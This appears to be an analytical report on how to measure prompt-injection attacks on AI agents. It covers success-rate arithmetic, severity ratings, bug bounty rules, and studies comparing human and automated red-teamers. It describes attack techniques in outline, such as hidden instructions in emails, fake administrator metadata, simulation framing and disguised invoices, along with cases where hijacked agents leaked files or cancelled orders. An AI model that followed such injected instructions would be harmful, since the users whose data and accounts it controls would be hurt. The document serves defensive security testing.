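Suppose an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone who uses an assistant. In tests, the assistant retrieves the email 40% of the time. When it does, the model follows the instructions 70% of the time, and when the model obeys, the interface sends the data out 90% of the time. The success rate of the whole path, per attempt, is the product:

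0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252

For any path with steps A, B and C, the rule is:

P(path) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The product can't exceed the lowest rate in it, so the attacker gains most by improving the least reliable step. Raising retrieval from 40% to 80% would double the success rate to about 50%, while making the last step perfect would raise it only to 28%. This may be why the team behind EchoLeak put so much work into getting Copilot to retrieve their email. Conventional software flaws, such as a missing permission check, usually work every time, so in many paths only the steps that depend on the model or the victim lower the success rate.

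An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.252)¹⁰ ≈ 0.945

An attack that fails three times out of four therefore succeeds about 94.5% of the time for someone with ten tries.

An attacker who can repeat a step in private, such as getting the model to write the script in Quarkslab's attack, is even more likely to succeed. If the model had produced that script 40% of the time, ten private tries would have yielded it at least once in more than 99% of cases. The attack's success rate would then have depended almost entirely on whether the victim clicked.

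### When the multiplication goes wrong

In the formula, the rate for each later step is how often it succeeds once the earlier steps have worked. Testers often measure the steps separately because it's easier. For example, they might paste the malicious email straight into the model and find that it obeys 70% of the time. In the real product, the email arrives among nine other messages, and the model might obey only 30% of the time. The path would then succeed in about 11% of attempts, less than half the original estimate.

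Two steps can also depend on the same hidden condition. For example, a company may be halfway through replacing a model, so half its users still have the old version. A tester finds that an injection works in 50% of runs and that a trick for getting past the link filter also works in 50%. Multiplying these rates gives 25% for the whole path. But if both steps always work on the old version and never on the new one, the path succeeds 50% of the time. With the same separate rates, the path never succeeds if the injection works only on the old version and the filter trick only on the new one.

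The same problem affects estimates of layered defenses. Filters trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same attacks. If two such filters each miss 10% of attacks, the pair could miss nearly 10%, not the 1% a developer might expect from multiplying the two rates.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent either. The 25.2% could be an average over many mailboxes, with the attack always working on about a quarter of them and never on the rest. Ten attempts on one mailbox would then be no more likely to succeed than one.

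Detection also limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 20% chance that the company notices and blocks the attacker. The chance of success within ten attempts falls from 94.5% to about 62%, and even attackers who keep trying until they succeed or are blocked would reach only 63%. A red team that has arranged for the company to ignore alerts from its tests will miss this effect unless it records which attempts would have triggered an alert.

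A tester should therefore run the complete attack path many times and count the successes. The success rate of each step is still useful for finding which step fails most.

### The January 2025 hijacking study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), gives figures for repeated attempts. The institute's staff used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

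The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious attack tasks. One required the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, and another required it to send all the user's cloud files to a stranger. The agent often complied with these new tasks too.

The strongest known attack succeeded against the model in only 11% of scenarios. The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81%. The team developed its attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one environment and measured them on tasks it had held back, so the 81% isn't just a result of tuning to the test. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need detailed knowledge of an agent's environment.

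To study how repeating an attack affects its success, the staff chose five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

The increase is large but much smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed practically every time. Both averages can be correct only if some scenarios had a success rate of about 3% or less per attempt. So the attack soon worked in some scenarios but kept failing in others however often the staff repeated it. An attacker would need a different attack in those resistant scenarios, and repeating a fixed attack 25 times doesn't show how easily someone could find one.

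Developers have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for a current agent. Nasr and colleagues' later results for GPT-5 Mini still show a gap between old and new attacks. CAISI has since studied the problem with many more attackers in a public competition, described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

### How many runs are enough

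If an attack succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. These are the rates reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were 27%, a tester would see 10 or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and 10 or fewer would be equally rare if it were 73%.

| Result | 95% interval or upper limit for the true rate |
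|---|---|
| 10 successes in 20 runs | 27% to 73% |
| 100 successes in 200 runs | 43% to 57% |
| 500 successes in 1,000 runs | 47% to 53% |
| No successes in 50 runs | Up to about 6% |
| No successes in 300 runs | Up to about 1% |
| No successes in 3,000 runs | Up to about 0.1% |

When OpenAI reported that CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, that could have meant any of the first three rows.

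The last three rows matter most after a repair. An attack with a 6% success rate would still fail fifty times in a row about one time in twenty. If the attack fails in every run, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on its success rate. After 3,000 such runs the limit is one in a thousand, which may still be too high for a product with many users. If an attack works at that rate and a criminal sends a thousand emails, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

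Multiplying the separately measured rates for each step combines their uncertainties. Suppose the 40%, 70% and 90% in the example each came from 20 runs. The product is still 25.2%, but its rough 95% interval runs from 13% to 47%.

Choosing the best of many attacks causes a different error, which is easy to make with automated batteries. If a battery tries 100 wordings of an attack ten times each, and every wording really works 10% of the time, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times. A tester who picks that wording and reports a 40% success rate overstates the true rate fourfold because of chance. Testers can avoid this by choosing the wording from one set of runs and measuring its success rate on another, much as CAISI's staff did with the tasks they held back.

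These intervals also apply to real use only if the test resembles it. If a test mailbox holds only three messages, the assistant will almost certainly retrieve the malicious one. A thousand runs on that mailbox would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be wrong for real mailboxes.

### What makes an attack severe

CAISI's 57% average gave the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand, which hid differences between the tasks. The malicious script often succeeded and had serious consequences, since someone who can run a program on the user's computer can go on to other attacks. Theft of a large amount of data succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that a low success rate is no reason to ignore it.

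The access an attacker needs at the start determines how many people could attempt the attack. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could have started EchoLeak, whereas Quarkslab's attack required an account on the medical platform. An attack that only an administrator can start may not let that person do anything they couldn't already do.

Severity also depends on what the victim has to do. Microsoft's severity guidelines for AI systems rate a prompt injection as "Critical" if it can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any interaction from them. If the victim has to click once or more, the rating drops to "Important". This first distinction is reasonable but coarse, because a single click on a familiar link and five clicks through security warnings get the same rating. Microsoft treats the guidelines as a starting point and also considers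 how easy the attack is to carry out.

It isn't always obvious what counts as interaction with an agent. EchoLeak's discoverers called the attack "zero-click", although the victim had to ask Copilot a related question. That seems fair, since people use Copilot to ask questions, and a user couldn't avoid the attack by being careful. Needing the question still lowers the success rate, and a tester should measure how much.

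The same flaw can affect one person or many. A malicious email reaches one mailbox, but the same text in a shared company handbook could affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

Some harms are easier to undo than others. An administrator can restore a changed setting and a user can replace a stolen password, but nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis. In CAISI's ransom task, the agent emailed the user's five largest files to a stranger and then deleted them. A backup would recover the files, but the stranger would still have copies.

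The type of data also affects the rating. If an attacker can make a model reveal what other users typed, Microsoft's guidelines rate the flaw as "Important" for confidential material and "Low" for general or public material. Testers therefore need to find out what real users type into a product, because the same flaw could be much more serious in a chatbot that discusses symptoms than in one that recommends films.

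### Where standard scores fit poorly

CVSS captures some of these factors, and FIRST's guidance on combined flaws accounts for the worst result of the whole path. Microsoft's severity rules for Windows follow a similar principle. If a flaw can combine with intended behaviour to produce a more serious class of outcome, Microsoft rates it at the higher class. This principle would suit an attack like EchoLeak, which depended on a Teams service working as intended.

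A CVSS score contains almost no information about how often an attack works. Version 4.0 has a field for whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, including whether it may take several tries, but the only values are "none" and "present". An injection that succeeds in 60% of attempts could get the same score as one that succeeds in 2%. This matters little for most conventional flaws, because the attack either works or doesn't once the conditions are right.

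CVSS also measures harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a computer system. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user to act may cause none of these. Microsoft handles harmful content separately and doesn't give it severity ratings. Its staff decide whether a report is in scope, considering how detailed the response was and whether the information was available elsewhere. Leaving out ratings avoids false precision, but it gives a product team no way to compare a dangerous answer with a data leak when both need fixing.

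A severity score normally applies to a flaw in a particular version of a program, but the harm from a prompt injection depends on the tools connected to the model. The score can therefore go out of date as soon as a developer adds a new tool.

A red team can avoid most of these problems by reporting the evidence with the score. "Twelve successes in 40 runs on a mailbox of 2,000 messages, started by an outsider, with one click from the victim" is far more useful to a developer than "8.1" alone.

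### What bounty programmes accept as proof

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws. Their rules show what large AI companies consider adequate proof, although each company also has an interest in limiting what it pays for.

Microsoft (2026) changed its standard on October 20, 2026, and now assesses each report as "Complete" or "Not Complete". A complete report gives a reliable, minimal proof of concept and clear steps for reproducing the problem. It also explains what the attacker needs at the start, what they could achieve and, as far as possible, the root cause. Microsoft's engineers should be able to reproduce the attack with little or no further help. Completeness doesn't affect the severity rating, but it can greatly affect the payment.

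Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays ten times as much for a complete report as for an incomplete one in every listed award. A complete report of a critical code injection earns $30,000, for example, and an incomplete report of the same flaw earns $3,000. A raw hit from an automated battery of tests, submitted without a cause or demonstrated impact, would probably count as incomplete if it qualified at all.

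The same programme excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, and cases where the model only pretends to run code. An address that redirects visitors to another site doesn't qualify for payment alone, but it can qualify as part of a more severe attack. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for a leaked system prompt either. That makes sense when a report ends with the leak, but Microsoft's own red team found that many of the most damaging attacks on agents began with learning how the agent worked. A researcher therefore has to show that the leak leads to a result that harms someone else.

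Microsoft's rules may give researchers a reason to report the flaws in an attack path separately. If one submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. A researcher with three flaws that each qualify for an award might earn more from three reports, although a developer would learn more from one report that explains how the flaws connect.

Under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026, a researcher can report text that hijacks another person's agent into leaking data or taking a harmful action, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Reports of other potentially harmful actions by an agent must indicate "plausible and material harm". The public programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking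 down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the problem must also have clear steps that would address it. An attack that relies on a general weakness of language models might not meet that requirement, even if it does serious harm.

The 50% threshold saves time for OpenAI's staff, who would see no success in about 42% of cases if they tried the 25.2% attack three times. But the threshold is too strict as a measure of danger. The same attack gives a persistent criminal a 94.5% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, and a criminal who emails thousands of people doesn't need a success rate close to 50%. The announcement also gives no minimum number of runs. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed in at least 10 of 20 runs about a quarter of the time, so luck could determine whether a report meets the threshold.

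Google opened a separate bounty programme for AI in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). It had previously handled AI reports in its abuse programme, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* credits the move with giving researchers clearer rules. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two examples of qualifying attacks. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes the product summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker's account. Both attacks harm a victim by making the product take an action.

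Google stated the principle more directly in its older criteria from 2023, which excluded incorrect output with no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path" to harming Google or a user.

Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or its data in its flagship products, but only up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's rewards depend partly on the type of flaw. In the standard table for its Copilot programme, critical "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, earns at most $8,000, much less than critical code injection. OpenAI advertises the highest maximum of the three, $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). These sums reflect which findings each company wants as well as how much harm a flaw could do, so they are a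 poor substitute for a severity rating.

Despite these differences, the programmes all favour attacks that harm someone other than the attacker. An automated report of 500 jailbreaks might earn nothing under Microsoft's or OpenAI's public rules, while a single injection that reliably sends one user's email to another user could earn thousands of dollars.

### Proving impact without harming anyone

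A tester can play both attacker and victim by using two accounts, sending the malicious email from one and using the assistant normally from the other. According to ITPro, OpenAI's safety programme requires any victim's account to be a test account that the researcher owns, and forbids testing that puts real accounts at risk.

The victim's account also needs data for the attack to steal. A tester can place an email containing a long random code in the account, then check whether the code arrives at a server the tester controls. Language models sometimes invent plausible data, but a model couldn't guess the code, so its arrival proves that information left the account. The tester should repeat the test without the malicious email. If the code still arrives, something other than the attack is sending it.

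An isolated computer serves the same purpose for attacks that run programs. CAISI gave its agent a command line inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that stood in for the user's machine. The agent could download and run the untrusted program without endangering anyone's real files. On a live product, the tester can choose a harmless command, as depthfirst did when its attack on OpenClaw wrote a word to a file.

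Planted data can show that an attack path works, but not what a real attacker would find by following it. The tester can partly fill this gap by listing what the hijacked account has permission to open. Reading real files to make the report more dramatic would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

Companies set limits on how far a demonstration may go. Microsoft allows researchers to prove that a database flaw gives them administrator access, but forbids them from using that access to run commands on the underlying computer. It also prohibits attempts to overload a service, automated tests that generate heavy traffic, and phishing. An older version of OpenAI's policy, from July 2024, told researchers who came across other people's data to stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete every copy.

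Such limits protect users but make some of the numbers harder to get. Researchers can't easily run an attack 3,000 times if they aren't allowed to generate heavy traffic. If they also can't send phishing messages, they can't measure how many people would click a link, so the success rate of any attack that needs a click remains partly unknown. A company that hires its own red team can allow more. It might provide a private copy of the product for repeated runs and let the testers send employees a harmless link under rules its managers approved in advance.

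The agreement should cover what happens when an attack goes further than expected. An agent told to forward an email may send it to real people if the test account has real contacts. Testers can prevent this by giving the account only contacts they control and by blocking outgoing mail to every other address. They also need a way to stop the agent and a record of its changes so that they can reverse them. Instructions that reach the agent's memory need special care because they may remain active after the test.

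Once the attack works, the tester has to tell the developer about it without revealing it to criminals. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the developer time to repair it before publishing. Microsoft requires this for all reports, and may refuse to pay researchers who don't comply or exclude them from the programme in future. The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy asked researchers to keep the details confidential until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report.

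Google also pays researchers only if they allow time for a repair, but gives them more freedom afterwards. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence" and explains that the company doesn't try to control which flaws researchers disclose or how. Researchers can send Google a draft for comments before they publish.

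## Human and automated attackers compared

In the published demonstrations, people usually built the complete attack path, but nobody gave a program the same job for comparison. Several studies have compared people and programs on a smaller job, writing an attack that makes a model misbehave. Their results conflict, partly because each study measures success differently.

In early results, human attackers did better than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues cite 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which human jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation got past the defenses of the time. According to OpenAI, automated attackers of that period often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. By December 2025, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that could find new and realistic prompt injections from start to finish, so comparisons from 2024 are a poor guide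 to current automated attackers.

### Many people against one search

Nasr and colleagues tested defenses with their search attack and a public competition, and the two shared 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The competition had more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had worked. Shorter attacks scored more points, so participants had a reason to keep trying after their first success.

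At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios. The automated search broke 20 of them (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario.

A large group has an advantage even if each member is weak. If 100 people independently try to break a scenario and each has a 5% chance, there is about a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds.

The search ran once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues note that its results varied a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have done better. The gain might be limited because every run could fail on some scenarios. More queries within one run would probably help less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

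The researchers also conclude that people needed fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50. But they count a scenario as broken once any participant succeeds within a given number of queries, which seems to leave out everyone else's failures. If 300 people each made 50 queries, the group would have made 15,000.

Comparing the search with individual people removes the humans' advantage in numbers. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which beat the other two. Picking the best of three people once the results are known favours the humans, and people also put more effort into some scenarios than others. On this evidence, one run of the search was about as good as one dedicated participant.

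The human participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, while the automated search received confidence scores from the filters it had to pass.

The share of human submissions that succeeded is even less useful for comparison. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, and 23.8% worked when the PromptGuard filter protected it. The rate was probably higher with the filter because different people attacked the two versions, or because people reused injections that had already worked, rather than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

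### Scripts and typed attacks on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated attacks had an advantage over manual ones. Its data comes from Crucible, a free practice site run by Dreadnode, where the researchers work. In a typical challenge, the user tries to make a protected model reveal a secret, either by typing into a chat window or by writing a program that sends the attacks. The data covers 30 challenges, 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025.

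The researchers measured how often a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it. Each pair of user and challenge counts once, however many attempts the user made.

| How the user worked on the challenge | Combinations of user and challenge | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |

Users decided whether to automate. Those who wrote attack scripts were probably more determined and more knowledgeable about security than the average visitor. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. A visitor who typed three prompts and left counts as a manual failure. The table therefore measures skill and persistence as well as automation.

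On 25 of the 30 challenges, users who automated at least some of their work had a higher success rate than those who didn't, so the gap doesn't come only from automated users choosing easier challenges. Many of these comparisons, however, include only a handful of automated users. Persistence mattered in some cases. One program made 614 attempts before a chatbot leaked the contents of a protected database table, and most people would have given up much sooner. On another challenge, a person needed only 12 attempts to get the secret by disguising the request as a riddle game.

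Self-selection might also explain why the mixed approach did worse than automation alone. A user who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so the mixed group includes people who tried by hand, failed, and then turned to software. Its lower success rate doesn't show that human involvement made the software less effective, but it doesn't support Mulla and colleagues' sensible recommendation that people find promising ideas and software explore them. Testing that recommendation would require assigning people to the different approaches.

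The "manual" and "automated" labels are uncertain too. The researchers couldn't see how users worked, so they classified each session, a run of attempts with no gap longer than five minutes. Simple rules marked a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer. A trained classifier handled less obvious cases and passed suspicious sessions to two language models. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. The final count was supposed to include any session that either model had flagged, but it was 868, lower than GPT-4o's count alone. Mulla and colleagues think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

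Manual users who succeeded took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated users. The labelling rules contribute to this difference, because quick solutions usually take few requests and sessions with few requests count as manual. People also have little reason to automate challenges they can solve quickly. We can't tell from these figures whether a person or a program would be faster on the same hard challenge.

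### GPT-Red and the prompt injection competition

OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, produced the most one-sided result. OpenAI reports that the model succeeded on 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for humans. Knowing what the human competitors were doing helps in interpreting these figures.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan hosted in late 2025. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each scenario, the organisers chose the user's request, the place where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action. In one, the user asked the agent to find urgent emails, and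 the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the final reply revealed it. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

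Wallace and colleagues took the competition's scenarios, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. They call their measure an average attack success rate, so the 13% for humans is probably the average result of replaying the human attacks against GPT-5.1, including attacks that people wrote for other models. It doesn't match either of the main measures in the original competition. No model's success rate per attempt was above 8.5%, and the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded was at least 35% for every model.

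Such an average depends heavily on where the attacks came from. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, including GPT-5.1. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, also highlights this. A small set of the best human attacks therefore succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more than 13% of the time, although the competition ran that model without extended reasoning and OpenAI may have run it with extended reasoning.

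The two best-known comparisons have opposite biases, because Nasr and colleagues compared one automated search with the best result from a whole crowd, while OpenAI compared a specialised attacker with what appears to be the crowd's average attack.

GPT-Red and the participants didn't have equal access either:

| | Competition participants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A choice of 13 models with hidden names; GPT-5.1 joined in the second main wave | GPT-5.1 |
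| Preparation | Each person's own experience | Training against a range of OpenAI models |
| What the attacker saw first | The whole conversation and the exact harmful action | Usually the latest user message and the original content |
| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict on request | The agent's response, sometimes with word probabilities and comments from judge models |
| Attempts | No equal quota; people could switch targets at any time | A limited number of queries |

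Human participants had some advantages, including a fuller view of the conversation. But anyone competing for a prize could spend most of their time on easier models, while GPT-Red concentrated on the model in the test. Wallace and colleagues don't mention whether GPT-Red had to keep its attacks hidden from the user, a requirement that would have made its task harder.

Another result from the same experiment suggests the average human attack was not hard to match. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it wrote one attack and could not test it on the target. It did much better when it could test and revise.

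OpenAI later replayed the human attacks on GPT-5.6, and a person's review of the results, which corrected one grading error, found that none had worked. But the replayed attacks were static. People who could study GPT-5.6 and revise their attempts might still find an attack that works, especially if they could choose a different scenario. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect. Their result shows a large advantage over typical attacks from the competition, but it doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with the strongest participants given the same target, time and feedback.

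### Seven experts and two automated attackers

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) used paid experts instead of a crowd to test a defense that turns outside text into an image before the model sees it. Models can read the words in the image but are less likely to follow them as instructions.

Seven experienced red teamers spent 144 hours attacking four models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without the defense. They could see the agent's replies and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model in at least one format.

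The researchers also used two automated attackers. The first trained a small model to write short endings for a fixed attack. The second used a larger model to write complete attacks and revise them based on how well they worked. The researchers then pooled all the successful attacks and replayed them on every model. The table shows how many of the 42 combinations of user task and attacker's goal had at least one successful attack.

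| Model | Format | Human attacks only | Human and automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Text | 41 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Image | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Text | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Image | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Image | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Image | 5 | 5 |

These counts come from the published percentages. Zhang and colleagues report a total of 45 combinations for the pooled attacks, but their percentages for these four models fit a total of 42.

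Human attacks account for every success on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The automated attackers had developed their attacks on other models, and these added no successes when the researchers replayed them on those two. On GPT-5.4 mini, which the automated attackers had targeted, they added 15 successes in text to the 20 that people had found.

The results show what software added to human attacks, but people's contribution on Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini is harder to measure because the researchers didn't publish the number of successes from automated attacks alone on the same 42 combinations. On GPT-5.4 mini, people might have found many cases that software missed, or none.

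The budgets weren't equal. The automated attacker that wrote short endings used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and made 200 attempts at each AgentDojo case. The other automated attacker produced 225 attacks for each model and format. Neither had training comparable to GPT-Red's, so people's strong results against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 don't show that people would also beat the best current automated attackers.

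### Where their findings overlap

People and programs sometimes discover the same technique separately. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, then checked the list by hand. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked in only 4.3% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red independently learned the same strategy during training.

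In Zhang and colleagues' study, human and automated attackers often used different styles. The automated attackers produced fake grading instructions and technical headers, while the human attackers favoured an ordinary-looking invoice with the harmful request at the bottom. Claude Opus 4.7 often resisted elaborate claims of authority that had fooled Haiku or the GPT models, but was more likely to fall for the simple invoice.

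Software can also make an attack look natural. One attack from Nasr and colleagues' search got past a filter by looking like a routine company policy about deleting temporary files. How natural an attack looks may depend more on which model writes it, and what feedback that model receives, than on whether the attacker is human.

Human and automated attackers can use the same technique and still succeed in different cases. In the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared, the crowd broke every one that the automated search broke. On GPT-5.4 mini, however, software found many cases that seven experts had missed. A company deciding whether to pay for both needs to know how many weaknesses each would find that the other would miss, which success rates alone don't show.

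A crowd's findings can come from very few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the groups, a single person wrote every attack, and it was a different person each time. One of these people wrote 63 attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and together those attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Inviting a hundred more average participants might therefore add less than inviting one more person that skilled.

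### The cost of human testing

Zhang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on their experts, or roughly $139 an hour. The experts submitted about 20 strategies an hour, and each successful strategy cost about $52.

Competitions look much cheaper. Gray Swan's prizes come to about $4.60 for each successful attack, but that figure excludes the organisers' work, the cost of running the models, and most of the participants' time. An equal split of the $40,000 in prizes would have given each person $86 for an event of up to three weeks. Competitions can keep prizes low because many people take part for fun, practice or reputation. A company can't count on people volunteering for those reasons to test a private product, and it may not want hundreds of strangers to see the product before release.

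The two prices are also for different kinds of results. The competition's count includes many close variants of the same attack, and participants could concentrate on weak models. The experts had only four models to attack, two of which were difficult to break. An expert can explain why an attack worked, which could save the developer more money than another hundred successful attacks.

Successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. Some of that growth came from people reusing strategies that worked, so twice as many attempts wouldn't necessarily reveal twice as many distinct weaknesses.

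None of these studies gives a comparable price for automated attacks. A search that makes 800 queries needs little human time once someone has built it. Very few companies could afford the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-Red, but OpenAI can spread that expense over many tests and also uses the attacks to train its products. Which option is cheaper therefore depends on whether a company already has a strong attacker model and how often it will use that model.

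### Testing whole attack paths at equal cost

These studies mostly compare single attacks. In AgentDojo and the Gray Swan competition, the organisers chose the harmful goal and where the attack text would go. Crucible's users had to extract a secret from a system built for the purpose. Unlike Quarkslab's testers, none of these attackers had to find several weaknesses and connect them.

GPT-Red's attack on a real vending machine agent comes closer. GPT-Red changed the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. But OpenAI gave it these goals, a description of the system and a simulation to practice in, and no person attempted the same task for comparison.

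A fairer experiment would use private copies of complete products, with user accounts, tools, stored data and a normal web interface. The builders would base attack paths on real cases but change them enough that neither a person nor a model could recognise a published example. Some copies would have no known path to serious harm, so that researchers could measure how often each team reported an attack that didn't work.

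The researchers would randomly assign experienced testers to work alone or with automated attackers. Random assignment would avoid a problem with Crucible, where the more determined users might have chosen automation. Testers working alone could use ordinary security tools but not language models, and in the automated condition nobody could help the software after it started. Every team would get the same documents, accounts and time limit. Nobody would attack the same copy twice, because they would remember any path they had already found.

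Each team would also have the same budget for each product. At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, about $2,800 would buy 20 hours of an expert's time. An automated team could spend the same amount on one long run or many shorter ones, but the budget would have to cover any human time spent setting up the software and sorting its hits. The researchers should report the cost of training the attacker separately, since a company that rents a model wouldn't pay it directly.

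Mixed teams should get $2,800 in total to cover both people and software. If they got $2,800 for each, a better result might come from the extra money. Zhang and colleagues' combined results have this problem because they include everything both sides found with separate budgets. The mixed teams could decide how to divide their money, and their choices would be evidence about which work people prefer to hand over.

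A team would succeed only if it reached an agreed impact, such as taking a random code from another user's mailbox. Someone who didn't know which team had found the attack would then repeat it on a fresh copy of the system. The researchers should also record unfinished paths, false reports and the time to the first success. To avoid the pooling problem, they should publish each team's results and the number of paths that each type of team found collectively.

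Such an experiment would be expensive. If two approaches had true success rates of 60% and 40%, the researchers would need roughly 95 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all three approaches at $2,800 per test would cost about $800,000, excluding the cost of building the products. Having all three types of team attack copies of the same products would reduce the number of tests needed, because differences in difficulty between products would no longer affect the comparison.

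## Automated agents that build attack paths themselves

Without a fair comparison of people and programs on whole attack paths, the best evidence of what programs can do comes from the systems they have already broken into. The view that people are still needed to combine weaknesses involves four separate abilities: finding a weakness, combining several, choosing a worthwhile goal, and judging how much harm a test could do and whether the tester has permission. A program could be excellent at finding and combining weaknesses but still be unsafe to run unsupervised.

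### Attacks with assigned goals

Vendy is an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, changes prices and orders products. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack Vendy with three objectives: to get it to cut a price, undersell a newly ordered item and cancel a customer's order.

GPT-Red worked from a description of Vendy and first practised on a simulation that closely resembled the live system, where it could message the agent and see which tools the agent used in response. After trying many messages there, it attacked the live agent and achieved all three objectives. Its attack included made-up metadata that seemed to come from a trusted administrator.

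Vendy was vulnerable because it accepted a claim of authority written in the message itself. Slack records which account sent a message, so software outside the model could check the sender before allowing a price change. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and reported in July 2026 that new safeguards were being tested.

The attack had real, if small, consequences for a business and its customers. The attack is weaker evidence that GPT-Red can combine weaknesses, because one false claim of authority seems to have been enough to achieve all three objectives. The simulation also helped a great deal, because an outsider with access only to the live agent would have had to practise on it, and its owners might have noticed the failed attempts.

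GPT-Red had more freedom in a test against Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the model GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI set ten data theft tasks that it had kept out of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red could choose which task to try next and apply what it learned on one to the others. It beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 on the harder tasks and used fewer tokens.

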